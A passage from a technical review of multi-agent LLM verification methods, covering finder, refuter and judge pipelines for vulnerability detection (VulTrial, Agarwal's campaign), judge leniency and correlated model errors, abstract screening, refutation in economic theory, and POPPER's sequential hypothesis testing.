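| Settle first, then search | 24 | 12.9 | 8.1% | 12.5% |

Repeating the search added an unjustified major criticism to only about five more papers, a weaker effect than Song found. Settling the list first nearly halved the number of papers with such a criticism, and omissions did not increase. When Zhang and colleagues removed the settling step, the share of these papers went back up to 14.2%. In a separate test with planted flaws, the two versions caught almost the same share of flaws (95.8% with settling and 96.7% without), but the version without settling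 raised false concerns about 10.8% of the sound examples, compared with 3.3% for the version with it.

Zhang and colleagues' judges were all versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so they may share blind spots, and they agreed only moderately on which criticisms were major. The study is still better evidence than either smaller one, because it held computing time constant and used papers that had played no part in designing the method. Its result is also consistent with the failure of Qiu and Gill's first prompts, which asked the critic to judge the existing findings but let either side settle a dispute without evidence.

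It is uncertain how far the smaller studies apply to current systems. Song tested one model on planted errors, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 are well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models may speculate less when asked to look again, or hold on to a correct objection for longer, so the exact losses from a second round or a naive critic will probably differ. The advice to review in a new session is better supported, since Khullar and colleagues found the effect in models from several developers, and more reasoning did not reliably remove it.

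## Deciding between finder and refuter

If the finder and refuter still disagree when their exchange ends, the judge has to rule on the finding, whether that judge is one model, a panel or a person.

### A mock court for vulnerabilities

VulTrial, the mock court that Agarwal mentions, leaves the ruling to an agent that took no part in the argument. Widyasari, Ang and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Trial Begin*, describe four roles, all for the same underlying model:

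1. A security researcher (the finder) lists possible vulnerabilities in a function, with reasons and likely impact.
2. A code author (the refuter) answers each one, either refuting it or accepting it and proposing a fix.
3. A moderator summarises both sides.
4. A review board (the judge) reads everything and rules each vulnerability valid, partly valid or invalid. It also gives a severity and a recommended action.

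VulTrial flags a function only if the board considers at least one vulnerability valid, rates it as severe and recommends fixing it immediately. Users who worry more about missed bugs can relax that rule.

The test used 435 pairs of C and C++ functions from the PrimeVul dataset. Each pair has one vulnerable function and one safe one, which share at least 80% of their text. A system gets credit for a pair only if it judges both functions correctly, so flagging everything gets no credit. The baselines were a single model that reasoned step by step and GPTLens, an earlier system in which an auditor lists vulnerabilities and a critic's scores determine the verdict.

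Widyasari and colleagues report that, with OpenAI's GPT-4o, VulTrial judged 81 pairs correctly, compared with 40 for the single model and 44 for GPTLens, improvements of 102% and 84%. Flipping a coin for each function would get about 109 pairs right. The systems do worse because the two functions in a pair look so alike that a model usually gives both the same verdict.

The published pair counts also imply how many vulnerable and safe functions each version flagged, which better shows whether it could tell them apart. The indented rows are variants of the version with a moderator tuned on 50 pairs that have either more rounds of discussion or one or two fewer agents.

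| Version, with GPT-4o | Pairs right | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 9.2% | 19.1% | 16.6% |
| GPTLens | 10.1% | 65.5% | 61.8% |
| VulTrial | 18.6% | 59.8% | 52.6% |
| VulTrial with tuned moderator | 22.1% | 57.5% | 47.1% |
| – two rounds of discussion | 20.0% | 59.8% | 52.0% |
| – three rounds of discussion | 18.6% | 63.2% | 56.1% |
| – no code author | 14.5% | 78.2% | 73.6% |
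| – no code author or moderator | 14.5% | 76.3% | 71.0% |
| – no moderator | 7.4% | 15.9% | 15.0% |
| – no moderator or review board | 2.1% | 95.6% | 96.8% |

VulTrial was better than both baselines at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones, but it still flagged more than half of the safe ones. The pair score can also mislead. With the older GPT-3.5, VulTrial got 68 pairs right for $7.46, while GPT-4o alone got 40 right for $8.10. But VulTrial with GPT-3.5 flagged 24.8% of vulnerable functions and 23.4% of safe ones, a smaller difference than with GPT-4o alone.

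Compared with the row without a code author, adding the code author as refuter removed 26% of the flags on vulnerable functions and 36% of those on safe ones. That multiplies the odds that a flag is right by about 1.15, compared with 8.5 for the refuter in the earlier examples. Without a review board, the code author's answers determined the verdict, and VulTrial flagged nearly everything. The untuned code author accepted about two vulnerabilities for each one it refuted, and accepting a single one was enough to flag the function.

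The moderator's importance is less certain. Removing it cut the score to 7.4%, but removing the code author as well raised it to 14.5%. All four figures for the version without a moderator also match those for a version with three specially trained agents to two decimal places, so one set may be a copying error.

Extra rounds of discussion made the court worse, and its pair score fell with each round. The code author accepted 1.7 vulnerabilities for each one it refuted in the first round, and three in the third. The security researcher withdrew a claim after the code author disputed it in 31% of cases. The board flagged more functions of both kinds.

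These models are old, and each agent saw only one function. In field use, VulTrial is one stage of a larger pipeline, described in *TitanCA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhang and colleagues who studied paper reviews). The pipeline has monitored more than 127,000 open-source repositories and found 203 vulnerabilities that maintainers confirmed and fixed. VulTrial makes the final decision on code that reaches it, but functions that match a known vulnerability skip it, so the total doesn't show how much VulTrial contributed. The team first ran VulTrial alongside a cheaper filter, then moved it after the filter because each case requires several model calls. This cut the cost per function substantially.

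### Judges that accept too much

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, measured how well models judge claims about code when no refuter takes part. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged all of it. Each piece of feedback points out a problem and suggests a fix, so it resembles a finding. Human experts reviewed the feedback from six of the models and judged about 92% of it valid.

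Most of the model judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this *agreeableness bias*. If a refuter with those rates accepted a finding, the odds that the finding is real would rise by a factor of only about 1.3. The problem doesn't show up in overall accuracy, because a judge that accepted everything would be right 92% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, at 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

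A judge that also reads a refutation may be less lenient, or it may accept the refutation just as readily. VulTrial's board became stricter when the code author took part, but only slightly more selective.

The order of the arguments may matter too. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had models choose the better of two answers, then choose again with the order reversed. The smallest model changed its verdict 32% of the time, and MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, did so 14.7% of the time. A cautious system could therefore show the judge the arguments in both orders and treat a changed verdict as undecided.

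### Letting a minority reject a finding

A majority vote doesn't correct a bias that most of the voters share. If each judge catches fewer than half of the false findings and their errors are independent, a majority vote will catch even fewer. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, a majority vote of 14 judges rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback.

They therefore tried a *minority veto*, which rejects an item if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. This caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. They chose the threshold of four using the human labels, so another set of judges would need its own threshold.

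They mainly wanted to estimate each feedback writer's precision without more human marking. The majority's worst estimate for the six writers was off by 4.8 percentage points, and the veto's by 2.8. The veto was also less affected by missing verdicts. Almost 10% of the judgments were initially unusable, often because a judge hadn't copied the feedback or line number correctly. Before that data was repaired, the majority's worst error was 14.8 points, but the repairs hardly changed the veto's results.

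The veto is useful as a filter only on a list with many false findings. The table applies the veto's measured rates to two lists of 1,000 findings, assuming the rates are the same for both.

| Real findings on the list | Real findings rejected | False findings rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 925 | 42 | 23 |
| 200 | 9 | 247 |

On the first list, which is about as clean as the students' feedback, the veto removes more real findings than false ones. On the second, which resembles the output of an eager finder, it removes 27 false findings for each real one, but 553 false findings remain. No voting threshold can fix this, because more than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges.

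### Correcting the estimate

Jain and colleagues obtained better estimates by measuring the judges' bias and correcting for it. Suppose a finder has precision *g*, and a judge accepts a share *v*⁺ of real findings and rejects a share *v*⁻ of false ones. The judge will then accept this share of the finder's list:

- share accepted = *g* × *v*⁺ + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *v*⁻)

If *v*⁺ is 0.96, *v*⁻ is 0.25 and the judge accepts 93% of the list, the finder's precision *g* is about 86%, seven points below the judge's acceptance rate.

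The full method fits all the writers and judges together by regression, using human labels for some writers to fix the judges' rates. With no labels, its worst error was 15.8 points. With labels for one writer it matched the best vote, and with labels for five its error fell to 1.2 points. The 1.2 is an average over tests with only one writer left to predict, while the veto's 2.8 is its worst result among six, so the method's real advantage may be smaller.

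The correction also assumes that a judge is equally lenient toward every writer. A project can use it to estimate how many false findings remain on a list, but not to identify them.

### Why more judges add so little

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, which suggests that using better models won't make a panel's errors more independent.

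Kim and colleagues also used some models as judges, with their answers serving as the key for marking the others. Each judge overrated weaker models because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. In code review, a judge could likewise confirm a false alarm that it would have raised itself, or reject a real bug that it doesn't understand.

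Asking one model several times adds even less. Yang and colleagues sampled each judge repeatedly on 419 pairs of answers. A judge's errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's. By the formula for effective votes, five samples are worth about 1.0 independent votes for Qwen3 and 1.3 for MiniMax.

The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. These figures poorly illustrate the value of larger juries, because when a judge is right less than half the time, adding independent votes should make the jury less accurate. The comparison across all the single-model juries is stronger evidence. Accuracy predicted as if the votes were independent was typically off by 8 to 9 percentage points, while a formula that included their correlation was off by less than one.

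Juries that mixed model families also fell short of what independent judges would achieve. Kohli's nine judges came from seven families but were worth only about 2.2 independent votes. On the main test, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, keeping only the best judge from each family lowered that number to 1.9. Errors were only slightly more correlated between judges from the same family (0.44) than between judges from different families (0.39), and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families.

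Across Kohli's tests, the best single judge matched or beat the whole panel. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy on the main test by 1.3 points, probably because Gemini's errors duplicated those of other judges. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a better result from labelling products for online shops. Its 21 combinations of judge and prompt were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still beat every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

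Even using a different kind of judge may not make the errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with specialised decision models from two vendors. Both kinds tended to make the same mistakes, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

None of these experiments involved disputes over bugs, where a judge can check a claim against the code. The correlations may be lower in such disputes, but developers should measure them before their system counts five matching verdicts as five pieces of evidence.

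### What a judge from another family adds

The clearest reason to choose a judge from another family is to avoid favouritism. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges preferred answers from their own family in all four families tested. Lu and colleagues found that strong reasoning models gained least from checking their own work and most from a check by another family. The gain from a cross-family check shrank as the two models' outputs became more similar, so using a model from a different company does not guarantee a benefit. Agarwal's cross-family critic serves the same purpose at the end of a pipeline.

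The outside judge also has to be capable enough. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify errors in stronger models' mathematics. The two strongest verifiers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each caught a smaller share of the errors in Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers than in any other model's, so even a strong judge from another family can struggle. In Song's experiment with planted errors, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than a fresh session of the model that had written the work.

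An outside model can also make its own mistakes. Song estimated that 9% of the false alarms from outside reviewers reflected gaps in their knowledge, mostly claims that a feature or tool mentioned in the work didn't exist. A judge with the same gap might confirm a false report that a function doesn't exist, so a judge from any model family should look the function up before ruling.

### Screening abstracts for systematic reviews

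A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, often a medical one. Researchers first read thousands of titles and abstracts to decide which studies might qualify. Leaving out relevant studies can distort the conclusions, so screening is commonly required to keep at least 95% of them. Most abstracts are irrelevant, just as most reports from a finder with a low threshold for reporting are false.

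*LLM-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Abstract Screening towards Automated Systematic Reviews* (Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade, 2026) compares three ways of combining models on 28 medical reviews with 66,622 abstracts. Three inexpensive models, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, answered questions about whether each study met the review's criteria. A program turned the answers into scores and ranked the abstracts, so that people could read the most promising ones first.

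In the vote, the program averaged the three models' scores. In the debate, each model saw the others' answers and reconsidered its own. For adjudication, the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro either read the other models' answers and then gave its own, or graded each answer to set its weight in the average.

The table gives the reading saved at 95% recall, compared with reading in random order. The reviews covered either diagnostic tests or treatments and other interventions.

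| Method | Saved, diagnostic reviews | Saved, intervention reviews | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash alone | 52.9% | 48.1% | $13 |
| Average of three models | 68.0% | 60.6% | $111 |
| Debate, then average | 57.9% | 58.9% | $526 |
| Adjudicator answers | 55.0% | 51.7% | $1,613 |
| Adjudicator grades | 59.3% | 52.5% | $1,613 |

The simple average saved the most reading, at less than a fourteenth of the cost of adjudication. A saving of 68% means that people could stop after about 27% of the abstracts, because the saving is measured against random order, which would reach 95% recall after about 95% of them. The savings varied widely between reviews. They are also theoretical, because the calculation uses the known answers to find the point where recall reaches 95%, and a team working on a new review wouldn't know when it had reached that point.

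Debate helped the weakest model, Claude 3 Haiku, the most. For intervention reviews, the saving from its ranking rose from 43.0% to 59.9%. But the models' answers also became more alike, so averaging them could correct fewer errors. The adjudicator chose Gemini 1.5 Flash's answer as the best in about half the cases. This could be bias, although that model was also the strongest of the three by most measures.

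These results are more encouraging than Kohli's, perhaps because the three models' rankings were only moderately correlated, at about 0.5. Averaging also keeps more information than a yes-or-no vote, since a strong yes from one model can outweigh weak noes from the other two.

When Akinseloyin and colleagues added a measure of how closely each abstract's meaning matched the criteria, the savings from simple averaging rose further, to 70.8% and 69.6%. With that measure, debate and adjudication came close to simple averaging on the diagnostic reviews.

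The ranking never discards an abstract. A code review system could do the same by showing maintainers all the findings in order of likelihood instead of deleting those that lose a vote. A real bug that the refuter wrongly disputed would then move down the list, but someone with enough time could still find it.

### When to ask a person

People are the most trusted judges but also the slowest. Jain and colleagues spent about 200 hours marking roughly 5,000 pieces of feedback on short school exercises, or a little over two minutes each. Judging a report to curl could take days. People's mistakes seem to be more independent of one another than models' mistakes are. Kohli estimated that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models provided.

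To save people's time, a system can send them only the cases that models can't settle. The panel that Paina and colleagues used to check bug reports came close to this. Two inexpensive models from different companies examined each finding and tried to demonstrate the bug. If they disagreed, two stronger models took over, and if those also disagreed, the panel recorded the finding as inconclusive.

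The panel confirmed 96% of the sampled findings that matched a bug the maintainers had fixed. Paina and colleagues also graded 180 findings by hand without seeing the panel's verdicts. They agreed with the panel on 93% of the 131 findings where both reached a conclusion. The other 49, more than a quarter, were inconclusive for the panel, the human graders or both.

Escalation can't catch a mistake that the first two models share, because the case ends when they agree. On Kohli's main test, the nine judges were still wrong 9.1% of the time when they all agreed. A project can guard against this by having people check a random sample of the settled findings as well as the disputed ones. The sample would also supply the human labels that Jain and colleagues' correction needs.

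## Testing findings by running something

Even unanimous judges can be wrong, but many disputes about code can be settled by running the code instead. If someone imports a picture of zero width and the website crashes, the bug is real, whatever the finder, refuter and judge thought.

Running a test can confirm a bug more conclusively than it can rule one out. A crash shows that the bug exists. If nothing happens, the bug may be absent, or the test may have used the wrong input, settings or program version. The lack of a result refutes a finding only if the finding predicted a result from that particular test. Agarwal's search for defects produced examples of both kinds of evidence, and it required a practical test only after ten reviewers had endorsed a flaw that didn't exist.

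### From search to test

The system in *Refute-or-Promote* starts from the latest stable release of the program, because maintainers often reject reports about unreleased code. To prepare, three agents collect past vulnerabilities from this and similar projects, and an analysis of the edit history identifies the code that changed most in the previous year.

At least three finders then work in parallel. Each searches a different part of the program and receives different background material, such as past defects, heavily edited code, the text of a standard or a checklist of common bug types. After one to three candidates have been reviewed, the finders start again with notes on which candidates survived, which failed and why. Agarwal calls this *stratified context hunting*. The notes should stop finders from repeating known mistakes, but they could also lead later finders to skip a type of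 bug that the refuters wrongly dismissed.

Each candidate then goes through the four stages: two rounds of argument, a practical test, and a critique by a model from another family. In the first round, both sides work at the same time, the refuters see only the claim, and a coordinating agent compares the results. In the second round, one of the two advocates reads a full summary of the work so far and the other starts without it. One of the three refuters also reads the full summary, another sees only the claim, and the third, a stronger model, gets a selective summary. The practical test may run on cloud machines if necessary. The outside critic starts from a short summary and a few places in the code.

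The second stage deliberately gives agents different amounts of information. If an agent that has seen almost nothing disagrees with the well-informed ones, Agarwal treats that as a stronger signal than agreement among agents that have all read the same summary.

A candidate with a strong argument but no successful test can still go on to the fourth stage, marked as unconfirmed, but the rules forbid reporting it in that state. If the outside critic refutes only part of a claim, the candidate returns to an earlier stage for repair. Across all the campaigns, this critic rejected about five candidates that had passed every earlier stage. In the search of libfuse, a library for building file systems, it also found mistakes in 3 of 19 fixes that models from the original family had approved, and three bugs that those models had missed.

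### What the campaign produced

The security part of the campaign rejected roughly 135 of about 171 candidates (79%). Agarwal ran two of the searches under the settled protocol, one on the colour-management library lcms2 and one on the cryptography library wolfSSL. Together they rejected 25 of 30 candidates (83%). With so few candidates, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from two thirds to just over 90%.

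The rejection rates for individual stages are harder to interpret. Agarwal reports that the first stage rejected about 63% of candidates and the second about 42% of the survivors. That would be about 108 of the 171 candidates and 26 of the remaining 63, or about 134 of the 135 rejections. That leaves about one rejection for the test and the outside critic together, although the critic alone supposedly made about five.

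Agarwal explains that the merged figures combine several waves of candidates rather than following a single group through four stages. Both the libfuse search and a review of compliance with FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptography, ran in waves. Later waves brought fresh candidates to the testing stage, so its combined list could be longer than the previous stage's. This explains why the totals don't fit together, but the number of candidates the test rejected is still unknown. Agarwal sorted the rejections into stages retrospectively, and nobody else checked the sorting, so the percentages are weak evidence of what each stage contributed.

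The clearest results are four CVEs, numbered records in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Two concern libfuse, one lcms2 and one the cryptography library OpenSSL. Maintainers also merged eight security-related fixes that didn't receive a CVE, though the status of two, both in wolfSSL, is disputed. The direct cost was about $250 for a model subscription, not counting Agarwal's time. Two further searches, of Chrome's V8 engine and the AI tool Langflow, produced only candidates that the review rejected.

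OpenSSL (2026) published its record on June 9, rated the flaw moderate and used an adapted version of Agarwal's proposed fix. Agarwal credits the discovery to a second OpenSSL campaign that began on March 29, after the method had improved, but OpenSSL says it received the report on March 18. If OpenSSL's date is right, the flaw was discovered before that campaign began. This discrepancy weakens Agarwal's comparison with the first OpenSSL campaign, which used more than 80 agents and produced no CVEs.

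### Ten reviewers and one test

During that first campaign, a finder reported a flaw in the part of OpenSSL that decrypts messages. Each message contains encrypted content and the key that unlocks it, and the sender has locked that key so that only the recipient can recover it. The locked key includes *padding*, filler that must follow a fixed pattern. If a program reacts differently to good and bad padding, an attacker who sends it many altered messages may gradually learn something secret from its reactions. Cryptographers call this a *padding oracle*.

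Ten dedicated reviewers, including a stronger model acting as arbiter, agreed that OpenSSL had this flaw. (Agarwal sometimes writes that all 80 or more agents endorsed it, but mentions ten in the detailed account.) The reviewers reasoned that valid padding meant the program had recovered the real key, so decryption would succeed and the outsider would see a difference.

That is true of the original message but not of an altered one. If an altered message happens to have valid padding, the key inside will still be wrong, and a later integrity check will fail. Invalid padding also leads to a failure, so the outsider sees the same thing either way and learns nothing.

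A separate model session with a fresh context compiled OpenSSL and tried three cases. The two with a wrong key returned identical values. This was a good refutation because those values would have differed if the claim were true. Agarwal partly blames a habit from reviewing the C++ standard, where agents could only reason about the text, and made the practical test compulsory as a result.

The test didn't rule out every padding oracle in this part of OpenSSL. In April, a researcher at Anthropic had reported a real one in the same message-decryption code, and OpenSSL included it in its June advisory. It arises by a different route and depends on how an application calls the decryption function. OpenSSL knew of no application that exposed it to a remote attacker and rated it low severity. A refuter that had concluded from the test that this code had no padding oracle would have rejected a true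 finding.

### The flaw that every refuter rejected

The opposite mistake happened with lcms2. A finder noticed that the library could miscalculate how much memory it needed when reading a certain kind of colour data. The refuters accepted that the arithmetic was wrong, but they believed only a file of at least 174 megabytes could trigger the error, and they saw no plausible way for an attacker to deliver one. In the fourth round they unanimously advised against reporting it.

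Agarwal then had another agent search the possible combinations of dimensions for a more practical trigger, and it found one of 4.8 kilobytes, about 36,000 times smaller. The refuters' objection depended on the claim that no smaller file would work. A failed search could have supported that claim, but a single small file that worked was enough to disprove it.

The successful agent had something specific to look for and could recognise it. Asking the refuters to vote again would probably have achieved less, since they all shared the belief about file size. Agarwal suggests automatically running an agent to try to confirm any finding the refuters unanimously reject, but hasn't tested the idea. If the five surviving findings from lcms2 and wolfSSL include this flaw and are all real, the refuters initially rejected one real finding in five.

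The flaw is now listed in the US government's vulnerability database, in NVD's *CVE-2026-41254 Detail*. The lcms2 project had already corrected the code in its development version, in two steps in February and March. According to Agarwal (2026), in *lcms2 <= 2.18 CubeSize() integer overflow*, the private report went to the maintainer on April 13, and the maintainer closed it four days later without replying. The report still had some value because users of the released versions were exposed, but one of the four CVEs records a flaw that the project had found or fixed without the pipeline's help.

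The maintainer's silence wasn't a refutation either. A contributor named sam pointed out on the same security mailing list that the project now deletes security advisories without checking them, because so many are spam, and asks people to get in touch directly.

### A test that measured itself

Tests can also raise false alarms. In the wolfSSL search, an agent wrote a program to show that the library leaked information about a *nonce*, a number that cryptographic software is supposed to use only once. The program reported a leak, but it had detected its own calculation of the nonce instead of anything the library did. Agarwal then added a rule that a test must measure the behaviour of its target.

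A control would usually catch a test that reports a leak where there is none. If the test still reports a leak after someone replaces a library function with one that can't leak, the test itself is producing the signal. The finder or advocate that writes a test may also be biased toward a positive result, if only because it was instructed to find one, so it could help to have a refuter examine the test as well as the claim.

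The new rule shows that the wolfSSL search helped shape the protocol, even though Agarwal describes it as one of the two searches that didn't. Those searches also benefited from earlier failures. Agarwal carried over about 30 of the 56 rules from the OpenSSL campaign to wolfSSL because the two libraries have a similar structure.

One mistake in wolfSSL could be found without a test. Three agents read the same passage of a specification and all got the order of some bytes wrong. A stronger model that hadn't seen their work noticed the error. Their agreement was poor evidence because models tend to make the same mistakes.

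### How much one campaign can show

Agarwal worked alone and knew the field well enough to choose promising targets and overrule bad rejections. Another operator might get very different results from the same instructions. The protocol changed throughout, so nobody can credit its final form with the early successes. Most of the strongest results come from programs written in C and C++.

Agarwal also never ran the system with one part removed. It would be useful to try sending every candidate straight to the test. The refuters might mainly save computing time, which would make them worth having when a test takes days to prepare but not when it takes seconds. They might also prevent faulty tests by clarifying what each candidate predicts. The campaign can't distinguish these possibilities, because two rounds of argument came before the test and rejected candidates normally never reached it.

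Because the test runs after the refuters have ruled, it can remove a false alarm that they let through, as it did with the supposed OpenSSL flaw, but it can't recover a real flaw that they have already rejected. A system with tests that take little time or compute could run them before the argument. If a test demonstrated the flaw, the refuter could then reject the finding only by showing that the test was faulty.

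Recall is unknown because Agarwal didn't measure how many of the 135 rejected candidates were real or how many flaws the finders missed entirely. Someone could at least answer the first question by taking a random sample of the rejections and making a serious attempt to demonstrate each one.

### Reviewing the C++ standard

Some work can't be run. The C++ standard, for example, is a document that defines what programs in the language mean. A mistake in it might be an ambiguous sentence or two rules that contradict each other, and running a program can't show what the committee intended.

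Agarwal nevertheless reports that about 20 of 23 candidates held up. All but one were editorial, such as faulty wording that doesn't change the rules. A careful reader can usually confirm those directly, so the low rejection rate doesn't mean finders are more reliable without a test. The committee's editors merged five corrections, and the committee accepted one more substantial defect report into its working draft.

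Compilers provided a partial substitute for a test. A compiler turns C++ code into a program according to its developers' interpretation of the standard. Agarwal's agents wrote 587 short pieces of code, ran them through several independently developed compilers and looked for disagreements. If one compiler accepts a piece of code and another rejects it, either a compiler is wrong or the standard allows both readings, and somebody still has to read the standard to find out which. Agreement proves less, since the developers may all have made the same choice where the standard is unclear. The broader campaign led to three compiler bug reports.

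The refuters also caught a false alarm that several models from one family had confirmed. The supposed defect was a deliberate decision, which no test could have revealed because it was recorded only in a list of changes between two versions of a proposal. To check a finding about what a text is supposed to mean, a refuter may need access to old drafts and minutes more than the ability to run tests.

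### Refuting economic theory

Economic theory offers more to calculate. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 propose results and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, try to break them. The roles differ slightly from those in code review because Codex's objections are the findings, and Koren checked whether each one was real.

The task was to improve a model of university grading. In that model, a student's results depend on ability and on how hard the courses are, so a statistical adjustment estimates ability by removing the effect of the courses. Claude had to design incentives that would discourage students and instructors from gaming the system. Codex overturned three of its claims:

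- Claude claimed that one version of the adjustment left students with nothing to gain from choosing an easier course, whatever grades everyone happened to get. Codex produced a small counterexample in which other students' luck affected the adjustment. The claim holds only on average.
- Claude claimed that payments to discourage generous grading could add up to zero, so that the university wouldn't have to subsidise them. Codex proved this impossible.
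- Claude claimed that the adjustment had to leave out a student's own results to be fair on average. The standard version already had that property, as a simulation confirmed.

The second refutation shows how an argument can be as decisive as a test. Suppose there are two instructors, who attract shares *s*₁ and *s*₂ of the students. A higher average grade attracts more of them. To cancel the benefit, instructor 1 receives −*β* log *s*₁ + *h*₁, where *β* measures how much instructors value enrolment and *h*₁ may depend only on the other instructor's grades. Instructor 2's payment has the same form. For the payments to sum to zero,

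- *h*₁ + *h*₂ = *β*(log *s*₁ + log *s*₂)

The left side is a function of one instructor's grades plus a function of the other's, so the effect of changing both is the sum of the two separate effects. On the right side, the effect of one instructor's grades depends on how the other is grading, because they compete for the same students. The two sides therefore can't be equal for all possible grades. Koren gives a version for any number of instructors. Anyone who knows the necessary mathematics can check the argument without trusting Codex.

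Koren found that Codex also raised many false alarms. It treated standard conventions as errors, demanded needless generality and overemphasized unusual special cases. The valid objections came with a counterexample or identified a specific step that didn't follow. Koren's rule was to check the algebra before accepting or dismissing any objection, but there is no count of how many were right.

A calculation also helped in a larger project with several agents, where one proposal was meant to reward graders for honest reports. A reviewing agent rejected it because a grader could do better by ignoring the student's work and always reporting the expected average. In a small worked example, that strategy scored −1.130, compared with −1.348 for honesty. However, Koren notes that the simulations used alongside Codex had each run with only one set of random numbers.

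A third method used a single pass by Claude with no outside check. Its document was the most polished and had the least evidence behind it. One person directed all three methods on one problem, and Koren warns that the mathematics in the paper remains unverified.

Mathematicians can sometimes go further by writing a proof in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. Koren explains that economists rarely have this option, because they don't yet routinely express ideas such as incentives and welfare in that form. Even a perfect proof wouldn't show that the assumptions make economic sense, so a person still had to judge that in this case.

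### Combining several inconclusive tests

Scientific claims often fall between these cases, because a researcher can test them against data but no single test is conclusive. If a system keeps testing until something looks convincing, it will eventually accept a false claim by luck. If five independent tests each have a 10% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 41%.

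*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system named after the philosopher Karl Popper that combines such tests while controlling the error rate. The starting assumption is that the claim is false, and the system looks for evidence against that assumption. For the claim that a certain gene regulates an immune signal, the starting assumption is that the two are unrelated.

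One agent proposes a consequence of that assumption to test, for example that the gene's activity doesn't rise and fall with that of other genes involved in the signal. This agent gets descriptions of the available data but not the data itself. A separate model checks whether the test is relevant, and another agent then writes and runs the analysis. The analysis produces a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the assumption were true.

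POPPER converts each p-value, *p*, into an *e-value*:

- *e* = *κp*^(*κ* − 1), where *κ* is a fixed number between 0 and 1

With *κ* = 0.5, which fits the published example, the e-value for a p-value *p* is 1/(2√*p*). A p-value of 1 gives an e-value of 0.5, and a p-value of 0.01 gives 5. The system multiplies the e-values and accepts the claim if the product reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. If *α* is 10%, the product must reach 10.

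Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and multiplies the stake by each test's e-value. If the starting assumption is true, each e-value averages at most 1, so the gambler ends with at most $1 on average. The chance of reaching $10 is then at most one in ten, because a higher chance would push the average above $1. This holds whenever the gambler stops, as long as the decision to stop depends only on results already seen.

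Huang and colleagues show four rounds for the claim that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of the immune signal interleukin-2.

| What the test looked for | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical interactions between the relevant proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlated gene activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
| Shared effects of genetic variants in immune cells | none given | – | – |
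| Links between rare variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

The first test counted against the claim, but the last raised the product of the e-values well past 10. The listed e-values multiply to about 61. The published total is half that, as if the third test had counted as another p-value of 1, but the claim passes with either total.

The guarantee holds only under conditions that language models can violate. If the claim is false, the null hypothesis of every test must be true. Otherwise, an irrelevant test can produce strong evidence for something other than the claim. Each p-value must also be valid given what the system has already learned, so the agent that designs the tests doesn't see the data in advance.

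To measure the error rate, Huang and colleagues shuffled columns of data to destroy any real relationships. The table shows how often each version accepted claims about the shuffled data, and then how often it accepted claims that the benchmarks treated as true. The limit on the error rate was 10%.

| Version | DiscoveryBench (six fields) | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% / 63.8% | 8.2% / 58.0% | 8.5% / 59.1% |
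| Without the relevance check | 13.4% / 61.0% | 34.0% / 89.7% | 30.0% / 71.7% |
| Fisher's method for combining p-values | 31.1% / 74.1% | 26.4% / 80.0% | 17.3% / 65.0% |
| A single coding agent | 7.8% / 38.3% | 0.0% / 1.0% | 0.0% / 2.0% |

These runs used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 claims, so the formula did not protect against tests that the model designed or interpreted badly. Among 128 failed runs, the most common problem was a misread p-value (36%), and another 17% involved tests that didn't follow from the claim. Newer models should satisfy the conditions more often, but a designer would still have to check the error rate on claims known to be false.

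A refuter with these rates would accept at most 10% of false findings and about 60% of true ones. At those rates, the earlier list of eight real findings and 32 false alarms would shrink to 4.8 real findings and 3.2 false ones, a precision of 0.60. If the program had one defect instead of ten, precision would fall to 0.13. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the extreme case, in which every claim a user submits is false and every claim POPPER accepts is therefore false too.

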